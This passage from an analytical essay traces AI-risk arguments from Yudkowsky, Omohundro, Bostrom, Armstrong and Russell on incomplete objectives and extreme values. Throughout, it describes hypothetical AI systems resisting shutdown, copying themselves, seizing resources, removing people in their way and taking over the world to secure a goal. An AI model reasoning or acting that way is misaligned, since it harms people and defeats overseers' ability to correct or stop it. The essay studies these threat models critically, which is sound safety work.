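The IBM 701 only printed menus, which Dantzig could ignore. From about 2000, a few writers on AI risk considered systems that would carry out their own plans and be too powerful for anyone to stop. They all thought a harmless-looking goal could end in disaster, but they gave different reasons: a literal reading of the goal, competition for resources, or a goal that left out part of human values. Competition for resources matters most for Russell's claim, because it explains why a system would disturb something that its goal doesn't mention.

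### Wishes with too many conditions

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* opens with a wish for a healthy body that reads like an insurance contract. One of its conditions rules out illnesses that disable the wisher for more than ten days in a row or fifteen days in a year. Dantzig added conditions in much the same way when he limited the bouillon cubes and then the bran, but he saw a new menu after each change, while someone with a single wish has to think of every condition beforehand. Yudkowsky described three kinds of genies: those that can safely be told to do what the wisher should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent.

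His main example is the Outcome Pump, an imaginary, mindless time machine that resets time when a result scores badly. A user wants to get his mother out of a building. He uses a photograph to identify her and tells the machine to score each future by how far she is from the building's centre. An explosion that threw her body across the street would score very well.

The score uses distance as a proxy for safety and doesn't depend on whether she is alive. That omission alone wouldn't lead to her death, since walking out would also increase the distance. But more distance always scores higher, so violent ways of moving her tend to score better. The father's wish in "The Monkey's Paw" is different because he asks for a fixed sum, £200, and more money wouldn't fulfil the wish any better.

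In a later note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky objected to readers who took it as a claim that a superintelligent machine couldn't understand human values. He said its point was the algorithmic complexity of those values, which is roughly the length of their shortest complete description. A machine might know that the user wants his mother alive and still maximise distance, because it scores outcomes by distance. The Outcome Pump supports the claim that such outcomes are possible. Yudkowsky's remark that no wish is safe with some genies is stronger, but it applies only to those genies.

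### Why a chess robot would take resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His argument doesn't depend on a badly worded goal. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot, which he said would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources unless somebody designed it very carefully.

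Omohundro's argument starts from a system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. If the system can improve itself, it will remove inconsistencies in its preferences, because they waste resources. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who can therefore drive in circles forever without ending up anywhere better. Using a theorem from economics, he concluded that a system without such inconsistencies behaves as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function.

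The robot's utility depends on chess, and it can't play if someone turns it off, so it acts to prevent that. More space, time, free energy and matter would also help it, as they help with "almost all goals", and its goal gives no weight to anyone it hurts in taking them.

A system tries to acquire more and more resources when it has a narrow goal that they would help it achieve. Consistent preferences alone don't cause this, since a utility function can be consistent and still give weight to other people's property.

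Omohundro's argument extends the parcel firm's trade-off between speed and insulation to the whole physical world. Almost everything people care about uses matter, energy or space that the robot could use for chess, so few unmentioned variables would be like the colour of the vans, which has no effect on the firm's objective. This is the best reason any of these writers gave for the word "often" in Russell's sentence.

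The argument only holds if more resources keep helping the system achieve its goal, though. A robot that scores every game it plays can always use another computer, but one that has to win a single game against a beginner gains very little from it, though it might make victory slightly more certain. Seizing resources also has drawbacks, such as provoking people to fight back, so the argument applies best to systems powerful enough to ignore those drawbacks. Even then there are exceptions, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

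Omohundro used "almost all goals" to claim a tendency in what systems will do to get resources. He didn't say that the variables left out of a goal end at extreme values. In the talk he used "constraints" for barriers that engineers put around a system, such as blocking its access to its own machine code, and he expected an intelligent system to treat them "as problems to solve". In a linear program, by contrast, the constraints determine which solutions count at all, so a better optimiser can't get around them. Someone who repairs a bad objective by adding a constraint, as Dantzig did with the bouillon cubes, has to make sure that the system can't violate it.

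### One missing value

In *Value is Fragile*, published in January 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality. He expected most futures without that inheritance to be dull and to contain nothing that anyone would mourn losing.

He supported this with imaginary minds that each have nearly all human values but lack one. The first lacks boredom, so it replays a single highly optimised experience until the end of time. The second enjoys the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has helped nobody. The third doesn't value subjective experience, and it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether the third was possible.

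He then qualified the claim, writing that there is "more than one" dimension of value whose loss would ruin the future, but that this isn't true of every dimension. He has also compared the problem to dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly, which doesn't connect the caller to somebody 90 per cent similar. This comparison assumes that values combine like digits, which still needs to be shown. The essay leaves most of the defence to his earlier blog posts, and he said it relied on about 75 per cent of their content.

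Yudkowsky's claim of "almost nothing of worth" is much stronger than the possibility claim, and he attached "very high probability" to it. It is still weaker than the unlimited-loss claim, because a dull universe has a value of about zero, not an arbitrarily low one. He spoke of dimensions of value but did not describe a set of permitted solutions or say where in their range the missing dimensions would end up.

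### Does losing one component lose nearly everything?

The forum post *On the fragility of values* illustrates the idea with a toy model. True utility, U, is the minimum of a hundred components such as friendship, love and autonomy, so a world is only as good as its scarcest component. A second function, V, is the same except that its designer forgot autonomy. An AI that maximises V has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so U will probably be zero as well.

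Suppose that the AI has 100 units of resources and that each component's level equals the number of units it receives. U reaches its maximum of 1 when every component gets 1 unit. Because V omits autonomy, maximising V gives autonomy nothing and each of the other ninety-nine components 100/99 units, which reduces U to 0.

If true utility is instead the *sum of the square roots* of the hundred components, more of each is still better, but each further unit adds less. The best plan again gives each component 1 unit, for a total of 100. An AI whose designer forgot autonomy again gives it nothing and divides the resources equally among the other 99 components, for a total of 99 × √(100/99), or about 99.5. The same outcome scored zero under the minimum, but here it is only half of one per cent below the best total.

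Inferring "nearly all value lost" from "one component missing" requires a premise about which trade-offs *people* would accept. If no amount of friendship and love makes up for having no autonomy, losing autonomy can ruin everything. If other values can make up for it, omitting one component usually does little harm, unless that component accounts for most of the value or can get so bad that it outweighs the others.

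The argument also needs a premise about the trade-offs *the world* imposes. In the example of the minimum, suppose that each unit of resources used for friendship also produces a unit of autonomy. An AI that maximises V then produces 100/99 units of everything, including autonomy, which is the best possible result under U as well. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* gave a real example, carbon dioxide, which the modern world produces in large amounts although nobody is trying to maximise it. The reply was that industry mass-produces only a few of the molecules possible in nature, so most things that nobody aims at won't appear as by-products.

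That reply is reasonable for things that don't exist yet. But the toy model starts with no autonomy, whereas people already have some, and an AI that merely ignored their autonomy wouldn't remove it. Omohundro's argument gives the AI a reason to remove it, because people who make their own decisions use land and energy and may also get in the way.

Yudkowsky's boredom example is fairly convincing. He argued that most maximisers would explore for a while and then repeat the best option they had found, because time spent on the second-best experience is time away from the best one. Many people would also agree that endless repetition makes even a wonderful experience nearly worthless. The example of a mind without subjective experience is less convincing, because leaving consciousness out of the mind's goal does no harm if any mind capable of making discoveries is also conscious.

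The post also describes a kind of error that does little damage. Suppose an AI maximises U + W, where W is a function whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The AI will choose a state where U is at most 1 below its maximum, since W can't make up for a larger loss. If U typically runs into the thousands, hardly anyone would notice. A slightly wrong objective is therefore not always a disaster, and it matters whether the error is a small added term or a forgotten component.

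In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) defined fragility more cautiously, as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. The word "tend" allows for exceptions, and an "importantly different" direction needn't be a worthless one.

Another commenter on the post questioned whether values were fragile at all. The commenter compared specifying values to writing down a twelve-digit number from memory, which is error-prone in one go but not when somebody corrects you digit by digit. On this view, the danger comes from having to specify every value in advance, and training with feedback would reduce it. Wiener trusted the same remedy, but only for machines that people can still inspect and stop.

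### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, asked what would happen if a machine put existing moral theories into practice. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They preferred "machine superoptimizer" to "superintelligence" because people tend to associate intelligence with good character.

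In their thought experiment, an unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years. Someone must then give it a set of consistent moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe forever. They called it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. The genie has enormous power and acts only on precise specifications, without common sense.

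A machine given the principle that pleasure is the only good would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the greatest possible pleasure. A machine told to minimise human suffering would find a painless way to kill everyone. One told to satisfy as many human desires as possible might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground.

The "smallest possible mind" example comes very close to Russell's sentence. The objective is total pleasure, and the size of minds isn't part of it. But matter is limited, and smaller minds leave room for more copies, so size goes to its lowest possible value. The parcel firm buys no insulation for the same reason. In the suffering example, the number of living people isn't part of the goal either, and it goes to zero. Muehlhauser and Helm also borrow an example from a Terry Pratchett novel, in which a golem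 polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. They didn't draw a general rule from these examples, but later writers named the pattern edge instantiation.

Their conclusion was more modest than their examples. They wrote that they couldn't show every moral theory would have substantially unwanted consequences, listed more than a dozen they hadn't examined, and invited readers to test others in the same way. In effect, they made the possibility claim for several theories and suspected that it held for more.

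They offered better evidence that people can't write down their true utility. In one experiment they cite, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs and asked the men to explain their choice. Very few noticed the swap, and the rest readily explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. If people are so unreliable about a choice they made moments ago, a list of everything they value will probably have gaps. The experiment doesn't measure how much harm a gap would do.

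Muehlhauser and Helm also doubted that rules would help. Citing Omohundro, they argued that a superoptimiser would treat a rule outside its goals as an obstacle, and could delete it from its source code or build another machine without it. A rule against harming humans could be made part of its goals, but it would need a precise definition of "harm", and a definition based on pain signals in the brain would bring back the problems of maximising pleasure.

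### Smiles and supercomputers

Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought many of these ideas together in *Superintelligence*, which came out in Britain in July 2014. He used the term *perverse instantiation* for a failure in which a powerful AI satisfies its goal in a way its programmers didn't intend. In his example, an AI given the goal "Make us smile" paralyses people's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles.

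Smiles are a proxy for happiness, and here the AI maximises the proxy while happiness presumably collapses. Electrodes or drugs might produce smiles more reliably than a good life does, which would explain why the AI doesn't simply tell jokes. A 2020 blog summary of *Superintelligence* fairly points out that programmers might not allow such a vague goal, but the Outcome Pump's user gave a precise goal and had the same problem. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, calls the idea very old and traces its use for AI back to the 1947 story "With Folded Hands".

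Bostrom's second concept, *infrastructure profusion*, can occur even when an AI interprets its goal correctly. EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines it as turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, at the expense of humanity's long-term potential. For example, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might convert the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminate humanity in the process. Its makers might get the proof they wanted, but the harm would come from how the AI pursued it, as with Omohundro's chess robot.

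In the same chapter Bostrom wrote that even an AI that only calculates the decimals of pi would, "in many situations", have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources. This is again a claim about a tendency to acquire resources. For his overall conclusion, he said only that we can begin to see the outlines of an argument for fearing catastrophe as the default outcome. According to a summary of the chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he also expected plenty of benign failures. His two concepts describe a goal achieved in an unwanted way and a goal pursued with enormous resources, but neither refers to extreme values of variables that the goal doesn't mention.

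### Who cited whom

These writers knew each other's work. Muehlhauser and Helm cite Omohundro's paper and several texts each by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but not the essay on fragility. Omohundro thanked Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, for comments that led to additions to his paper. EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* lists a 2010 paper by Shulman on Omohundro's drives.

Muehlhauser and Helm do not cite Wiener, though their reference list is long. For an early discussion of their subject, they cite the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who warned in 1984 that the more freedom we give our servants to choose their methods, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. Their closest source to operations research, the field that includes linear programming, is a textbook on decisions with several objectives, which they cite for a theorem about combining different people's preferences. Yudkowsky's essay on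 fragility mentions neither Wiener nor operations research. Omohundro named von Neumann and Aumann in his talk, but for utility theory rather than operations research.

Minsky may also be the source of the Riemann example, according to Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, which adds that Yudkowsky discussed it in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The 2010 edition of the AI textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig reports Minsky's speculation that an AI working on the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Muehlhauser and Helm cite the same edition for the example of the machine that ends suffering by killing everyone. Russell had therefore published a version of the resource argument at least four years before he wrote about unconstrained variables.

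## What did Stuart Russell write in 2014, and does it hold as worded?

Russell wrote the sentence for Edge.org, a website that publishes discussions among scientists. In November 2014 its publisher, John Brockman, posted a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and asked for comments of up to 500 words. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argued that the fear of machines taking over re-creates old religious ideas. He imagined cheap drones that kill people at random, and said it makes no difference whether teenagers or an algorithm direct them, because the drones do the harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2014), wrote that Edge framed the debate partly as a discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and partly as a response to warnings by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

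Russell was one of eighteen people who commented on Lanier's talk. A reader at the time regretted that Russell's comment had appeared much later than the others, so its date, 14 November 2014, is probably the date of the talk.

The title, *Of myths and moonshine*, refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933. The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell conceded that this doesn't prove AI will end the world, but he thought no proof was needed, only a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". By that standard, he needed to say only that optimisers can set unconstrained variables to extreme values, not that they "often" do.

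Russell complained that many contributors had answered bad arguments for worrying about AI and ignored the better ones by "Omohundro, Bostrom, and others". This documents his link to those two, but he named nobody from operations research.

Russell worried about machines that make very good decisions, where "good" means that the decisions score well on a utility function, presumably one specified by a human designer. He saw two problems. The function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. And any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help it do its task. The sentence about variables comes after these two points. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes all three together, which is the fairest way to quote the sentence, because someone who reads it alone misses the point about resources.

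### What the words commit him to

Russell wrote that a system "optimizing a function of n variables", when its objective depends on only k < n of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution "may be highly undesirable". He gave no proof or source, and illustrated the point with the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas.

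Let x stand for the variables in the objective and y for the rest. If "unconstrained" means that y can take any value regardless of x, Russell's sentence is false as a statement about optima, because once the system has found the best x, every y gives the same score, as with the colour of the parcel firm's vans.

The claim therefore needs a constraint that ties y to x. With such a constraint, the best score the system can reach by choosing x can depend on the value of y. If v(y) is that best score, an optimiser will end up at whichever y has the highest v(y), so v works like an objective for the variables left out of the stated one. If v keeps rising or keeps falling over the whole range of y, then y ends at an extreme value, as insulation did at the parcel firm.

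But v can also peak in the middle. Suppose the firm wants each driver to deliver as many parcels a day as possible, and a driver has 16 hours to divide between sleep and driving. After h hours of sleep he delivers 2h parcels an hour, or 2h(16 − h) parcels a day. He delivers none with no sleep, 96 with four hours, 128 with eight and 96 with twelve. Sleep isn't part of the objective, and the firm may not care about it. Yet he delivers the most with eight hours of sleep, halfway along the range, because he works slowly when he's tired.

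So whether "often" is true depends on how frequently v only rises or only falls across the whole range. Russell's point about resources is a reason to expect this for land, energy and matter, but a poor reason to expect it for things a system needs at the right level, such as the temperature in its own computer room. Russell did not estimate which kind is more common among the things people care about.

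"Extreme" is ambiguous too. It can mean at the end of the permitted range, which is the natural reading in optimisation theory, or far from what people are used to. The looser meaning makes the claim easier to defend and is closer to what people fear. For example, a city at sixty degrees Celsius would be uninhabitable, though much hotter cities are physically possible.

Russell says that optimisers will "often" set unconstrained variables to extreme values, but only that the result "may" be bad if people care about one of those variables. Summarising this as "incomplete objectives often end in disaster" wrongly applies his "often" to the harm.

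### The first readers

Within weeks, somebody reposted the comment on an online forum about AI risk and praised it as an extraordinarily good introduction to the issue. Most replies were about other things, such as whether humans have utility functions and whether MIRI had influenced Russell. One reader pointed out that Russell's textbook with Norvig already cited a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky, a citation that also documents the link between MIRI and Russell.

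In one exchange in the replies that bears on Russell's sentence, a newcomer asked why a machine couldn't just follow a rule against doing things to people or their property without permission. Somebody answered that every action affects others, since saying a word makes someone hear it and an AI draws a little electricity from the grid even when it only thinks. A strict rule would therefore constrain every variable, including the colour of the vans, and probably leave no permitted plan. A usable rule would have to specify which effects matter, but the designer left things out of the objective because nobody could list those effects.

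A member of a reading group on *Superintelligence* called Russell's sentence a concise mathematical description of perverse instantiation, Bostrom's term for satisfying a goal in an unintended way. The match is loose, because the sentence describes infrastructure profusion just as well. An AI that turns the solar system into computers also sacrifices things its goal leaves out. The same reader asked for more information about this behaviour occurring in practice, which was the right question because Russell claimed it happens "often". The diet problems would have been a partial answer, since salt that wasn't mentioned in them reached unhealthy levels, though not extreme values.

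### Aiming for fifteen widgets

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong wrote in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* that it is "not immediately obvious" that Russell's claim is true. He thought the claim was likely to hold when a system pushes some variable in its objective to a value nobody would normally encounter. He was less sure about systems that only have to reach ordinary values.

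In his example, an AI makes widgets and can choose among five policies. Conventional production gives 10 widgets, efficient production 15 and innovative methods 30. Dominating the world's widget industry gives 10,000, and taking over the world to optimise the universe for widgets gives 10⁶⁰. An AI that maximises widgets will prefer to take over the world. An AI that has to make 15, or somewhere between 20 and 30, seems not to need that much power and might just do its job.

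Armstrong then argued that the danger comes back through chance. Let w be the number of widgets and give the AI the score −(w − 15)², which is highest when w is exactly 15. Suppliers fail and machines break, so w varies, and the AI can only maximise the expected score:

E[−(w − 15)²] = −Var(w) − (E[w] − 15)²

The last term is zero when the average is 15, which an ordinary factory can achieve. The variance is harder to eliminate, and any reduction improves the score, so the AI has a reason to build spare capacity, take control of its supply chain and remove people who might get in its way. Armstrong added that squaring is not essential, since a score that peaks at 15 will also penalise spread around 15. He recalled that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made a similar point with the example of an AI that takes over the world and builds cameras to make sure it has produced exactly 15 widgets.

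The algebra is right, but it doesn't show how strong this incentive is. Suppose the ordinary factory averages 15 widgets with a variance of 1, for an expected score of −1. No score can exceed 0, so control of the world would gain the AI at most one point. If it tries and fails, and the authorities close the factory, it makes no widgets and scores −225. Trying is then worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 225. For the AI that maximises widgets, success would yield 10⁶⁰ widgets instead of 15, so almost any chance of success would justify the attempt.

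With a modest target, a system therefore has reason to attempt a takeover only if it is nearly certain to succeed. This greatly reduces the risk from systems that people can still resist, but offers little protection against one they can't.

One of Armstrong's readers gave a reason why even the modest AI might try to take over the world. If it could succeed, perhaps a rival could too, and a rival with other goals might close the factory. If there is a one per cent chance of that, the AI loses more than two points on average by doing nothing. An attempt with a smaller chance of failure is then safer. The reader also asked whether the AI could stop its rivals without taking over the world, but left the question open.

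Armstrong's answer fits an exact target better than the range from 20 to 30. If every number in the range scores the same and output never strays outside 23 to 27, the AI gains nothing by making output steadier. It might still guard against rare accidents that would push output out of the range, because it is maximising the probability of staying inside. A designer could avoid this by having the AI accept any plan with, say, a 99 per cent chance of success. But a plan to take over the world would also meet that threshold, so the designer would need some other reason to expect the AI to pick the harmless plan.

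The argument also doesn't quite support Russell's wording, which is about variables the score doesn't depend on. The variance of w goes to its limit, but the score depends on that variance. Spare capacity is one of the variables the score leaves out, but it might be high without being as high as possible. Armstrong showed that a limited goal can still give a system a reason to seize control, reaching Omohundro's conclusion by a different argument.

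Another reader asked why anyone would leave variables out of the objective instead of including them all and giving some low weights. Someone replied that people don't yet know how to express everything they care about in mathematics or code. That is true, but low weights can give a poor result even if the objective includes everything people care about. In the earlier example of speed and quiet, where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and true utility is x + y, suppose the optimiser maximises speed plus a small weight times quiet. If the weight is below 1/19 (about 0.05), the optimum still has no quiet. With a weight of 0.1, quiet rises to about 0.86 and true utility to about 5.05. True utility is 4.25 when the objective ignores quiet, and the highest possible is 6.64.

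### Would an uncertain machine hold back?

The post *AGI is likely to be cautious* calls Russell's claim "likely to be untrue in the real world". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what people can do, or more.) It argues that a system will probably choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly, and that no system does.

A machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible, and able to use the whole solar system to make them, would still have good reason to learn more first, to use only resources it is sure it can spare, and to avoid steps it can't undo. Undiscovered physics might make its plan a poor one, and distant adversaries might notice the energy it uses and destroy it. The post suggests that this caution would appear only above a certain level of intelligence, and would be more likely in systems trained to give more weight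 to the distant future.

Even if the post's argument is correct, the extreme values would mostly just arrive later. The post doesn't claim that any of this would save humanity. A machine could store human DNA and treat our extinction as reversible, and the post says the rampant paperclip-making would "come eventually".

Some commenters doubted that there would be much delay. One pointed out that learning about the universe also takes resources. A machine trying to learn about distant parts of space would have reason to get a telescope much better than any on Earth, and to make sure that nobody could switch the machine off in the meantime. This objection is strong because it uses the post's own premise. If information is valuable, then land, energy and freedom from interference help the machine get it, and v(y) for everything else people do with land and energy slopes the same way as before.

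Others questioned how far the hypothetical adversaries would restrain the machine. Human activity already uses a visible amount of power, and the machine might take over the world with less. Seizing the Earth isn't extreme by cosmic standards, and if the machine did it without killing anyone, it could decide later whether to go further. A commenter observed that one can justify any behaviour by imagining a powerful watcher who punishes everything else. Another feared that cautious systems would lose to a reckless one.

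One commenter proposed avoiding the problem by never giving a machine a goal about the number of paperclips in the universe. Separate systems would cut wire, fold clips and pack boxes in short sessions, and forget everything afterwards. A system whose session ends in an hour has little reason to acquire the resources of a solar system. Another person replied that factories prove some work can be split up like this, but perhaps not most of the work people want from AI. The two also discussed car design, where a part that turns out too large may force changes to the whole body.

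Another objection was that Russell's sentence rests on "a straightforward claim from optimization theory", which the post hadn't addressed. The poster accepted this, but hadn't found the claim by searching online or leafing through Boyd's textbook *Convex Optimization*, and asked where else to look. The poster then assumed that the claim holds in classical optimisation, but argued that the real world is different because a machine there may enter a state it can't leave, while an optimiser on paper can try any value and go back. For example, if a black hole swallowed the Earth, no later plan could bring it back. In the poster's view, a sensible machine would therefore build a model, test its ideas there, and keep its options open. The poster suspected that extreme values are harder to reverse than ordinary ones, but called this the most "handwavy" part of the argument.

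The poster conceded too much about classical optimisation. In a *convex* problem, any weighted average of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and its score is at least the same weighted average of their scores. So v(y) has only one peak, possibly with a flat top, but the peak need not be at the edge of the range. The driver's sleep problem is convex, for example, and its peak is at eight hours. No textbook could therefore prove Russell's sentence for convex problems in general. A proof would need a further condition on how the feasible set links the unmentioned variables to the objective.

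The critics were still right that uncertainty alone doesn't refute Russell. A machine that avoids irreversible steps preserves only the options that might help it make paperclips. If it assigns a negligible probability to coral reefs ever helping, it has little reason to preserve them.

### How Russell put it later

In 2015 Russell helped set out a research agenda that accompanied an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) don't repeat the claim about extreme values, but they write that a system may meet its formal requirements and still behave in ways people find "highly undesirable". Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt. The objective leaves out the cleanliness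 of the floor, which goes up and down rather than to an extreme.

They also say how common or likely other problems are. Errors in specifications are "ubiquitous" when people verify software. An effect like Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it) is "likely to occur" once systems become very capable, as they try to manipulate their own reward signals. The three are more cautious about resources than Russell had been a year earlier. They report that others have argued that systems tend to acquire resources, and ask for research into when doing so is the best strategy, including for goals with a limited scope and for systems that care little about the distant future.

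In later talks Russell often used older warnings and jokes. *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019), a set of lecture slides, puts Wiener's sentence about purposes next to King Midas and the line "You can’t fetch the coffee if you’re dead", which sums up why a machine with almost any task would resist being switched off. In a Future of Life Institute article, he attributes the risk to the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. He had also raised irreversibility in the 2014 comment, but unpredictability is a different worry, since a system that reliably set every unmentioned variable to its limit would be fairly easy to predict.

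In slides from September 2020, Russell applies the idea to social media. He argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks learns what people want but also changes them so that they become more predictable. *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book, Human Compatible* reports a similar argument from his 2019 book and adds that, in practice, users become more extreme in their political views.

If this happens, it would be a case of an optimiser moving a variable that its objective leaves out. It would be weaker evidence that optimisers push such variables to extremes, because the algorithm does better when users are predictable, and a moderate who always clicks on the same kind of article would be as predictable as a radical. The summary's claim that such algorithms have already caused much damage is also tentative, as it is qualified with "arguably".

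The 2020 slides conclude, "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" In the example of speed and quiet, this is true only beyond a certain point. Both start at 2, for a true utility of 4. A modest optimiser that uses only spare resources can raise speed to 4 without changing quiet, which brings true utility up to 6. A more powerful one also reduces quiet to zero to gain another quarter of a unit of speed, and true utility falls to about 4.25.

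Russell's strongest wording is in *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for the journal *Dædalus*, where he writes that "all that is needed to assure catastrophe" is a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly. The essay doesn't mention extreme values, and this passage lacks the hedges of 2014. Russell argues that we should expect incomplete objectives because the real world is much harder to describe than a Go board. But he doesn't show that every incomplete objective leads to catastrophe, and the toy model with the sum of square roots showed that some don't.

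The essay is more convincing about the remedy. In 2014 Russell called for systems that are "provably aligned with human values", and compared this to containment in nuclear fusion, which researchers treat as part of their work. By 2019 he had a design in mind. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) lists its three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. According to *If We Succeed*, such a robot will generally avoid changing features of the world whose value it doesn't know.

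This addresses unmentioned variables. At the parcel firm, Russell's robot would leave the noise and the drivers' sleep as they were until it had found out whether anyone minded, because they might matter to people. The cautious paperclip machine also leaves things alone when it is unsure, but it is unsure about physics, and it stops holding back once it has learned enough.

In an interview published as *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell says that such a machine would sometimes refuse to help because people don't want to lose their autonomy, much as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. In the toy model of fragile values, the designer forgot to include autonomy. Russell's machine wouldn't need anyone to specify it, provided that the machine could learn from people's behaviour that they care about it.

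Even this robot can't leave everything unchanged. It uses electricity and takes up space, and almost anything useful it does will change something nobody has told it about. As with the rule about asking permission, the robot has to learn from people which changes are too small to matter.

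## How did the warning become something that could be modelled?

Nobody could test or prove Russell's "often" without saying which problems it covered. Between 2015 and 2019, AI safety researchers restated the warning in ways that were easier to analyse. Some also compared AI systems with employees whose contracts leave things out, a problem economists had studied for decades.

### The best solution is a strange one

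Yudkowsky called the problem *edge instantiation* and wrote about it on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. He proposed that for most goals people might try to write down or teach, the best-scoring solution will lie at an edge of the available options and look weirdly extreme to people.

"Most" is at least as strong as Russell's "often". But the edge can involve any feature of a solution, whether or not the objective depends on it, and "weirdly extreme to people" uses the looser of the two meanings of "extreme".

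The claim is more plausible when there are many options, and Arbital has an entry on how many ways there usually are to accomplish something in the real world. Suppose a hotel uses a system to raise its average guest rating, and the system can generate a million plans, a thousand of them ordinary, such as buying better mattresses. If a plan's score were unrelated to whether it was ordinary, the highest-scoring plan would be ordinary only one time in a thousand.

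A plan's score is usually related to how ordinary the plan is, though, because many plans became ordinary by working well. So the claim needs a reason to think that strange plans score better. In the hotel example, deleting every bad review produces a perfect rating, which new mattresses won't do because they won't please everybody.

Yudkowsky also expected the problem to be hard to patch. If the hotel forbids deleting reviews, the next-best plan may be to hide them. Dantzig's program similarly replaced bouillon cubes with bran, and then bran with molasses.

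### A vase in the way

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues wanted to discuss accidents without relying on superintelligence. They worked mostly on *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, so the reward function is its objective. They imagined a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over.

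"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls it a *negative side effect* when a robot breaks a vase while doing its task. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" to the rest, and the robot may then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and many other things.

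The parcel firm keeps cutting insulation as long as that increases speed, but the robot breaks the vase only because it is in the way. A vase half a metre to the left would survive, and the robot has no reason to seek out others. The example therefore explains why a system might change something its objective omits, but not why that thing should end at an extreme value. When Amodei and colleagues write that such objectives may "frequently give undesired results", they make a claim that Russell had avoided, about how often the results are bad.

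They justified this by arguing that side effects should be negative on average, because such effects disrupt a state of affairs that may already reflect what people want. For example, somebody chose where to put the vase. The argument helps to explain why "extreme" would mean "bad", a gap Neth pointed out, at least in places that people have arranged to suit themselves. It helps less in other places, such as where a robot is clearing rubble after an earthquake.

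A general remedy would be to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, but "change" is hard to define. If the penalty grows with how far the room is from its initial state, the robot will also try to stop people from changing the room. One could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

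Penalising the robot's influence has its own problems. One standard measure of influence is how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, so a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit. The penalty might also lead a robot to smash a vase to remove its own ability to smash it later.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small test based on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a grid and can get one stuck for good. The agent has to reach its goal without making a change to the grid that it can't undo. The paper also describes a problem with comparing the result to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, since the agent may complete its task and then restore that outcome. For example, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might put the vase back on the belt after collecting the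 reward.

### Choosing from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, tried to limit the harm without defining it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Taylor proposed a *quantilizer*, which starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top tenth, or some other fraction q, instead of always picking the best-scoring one.

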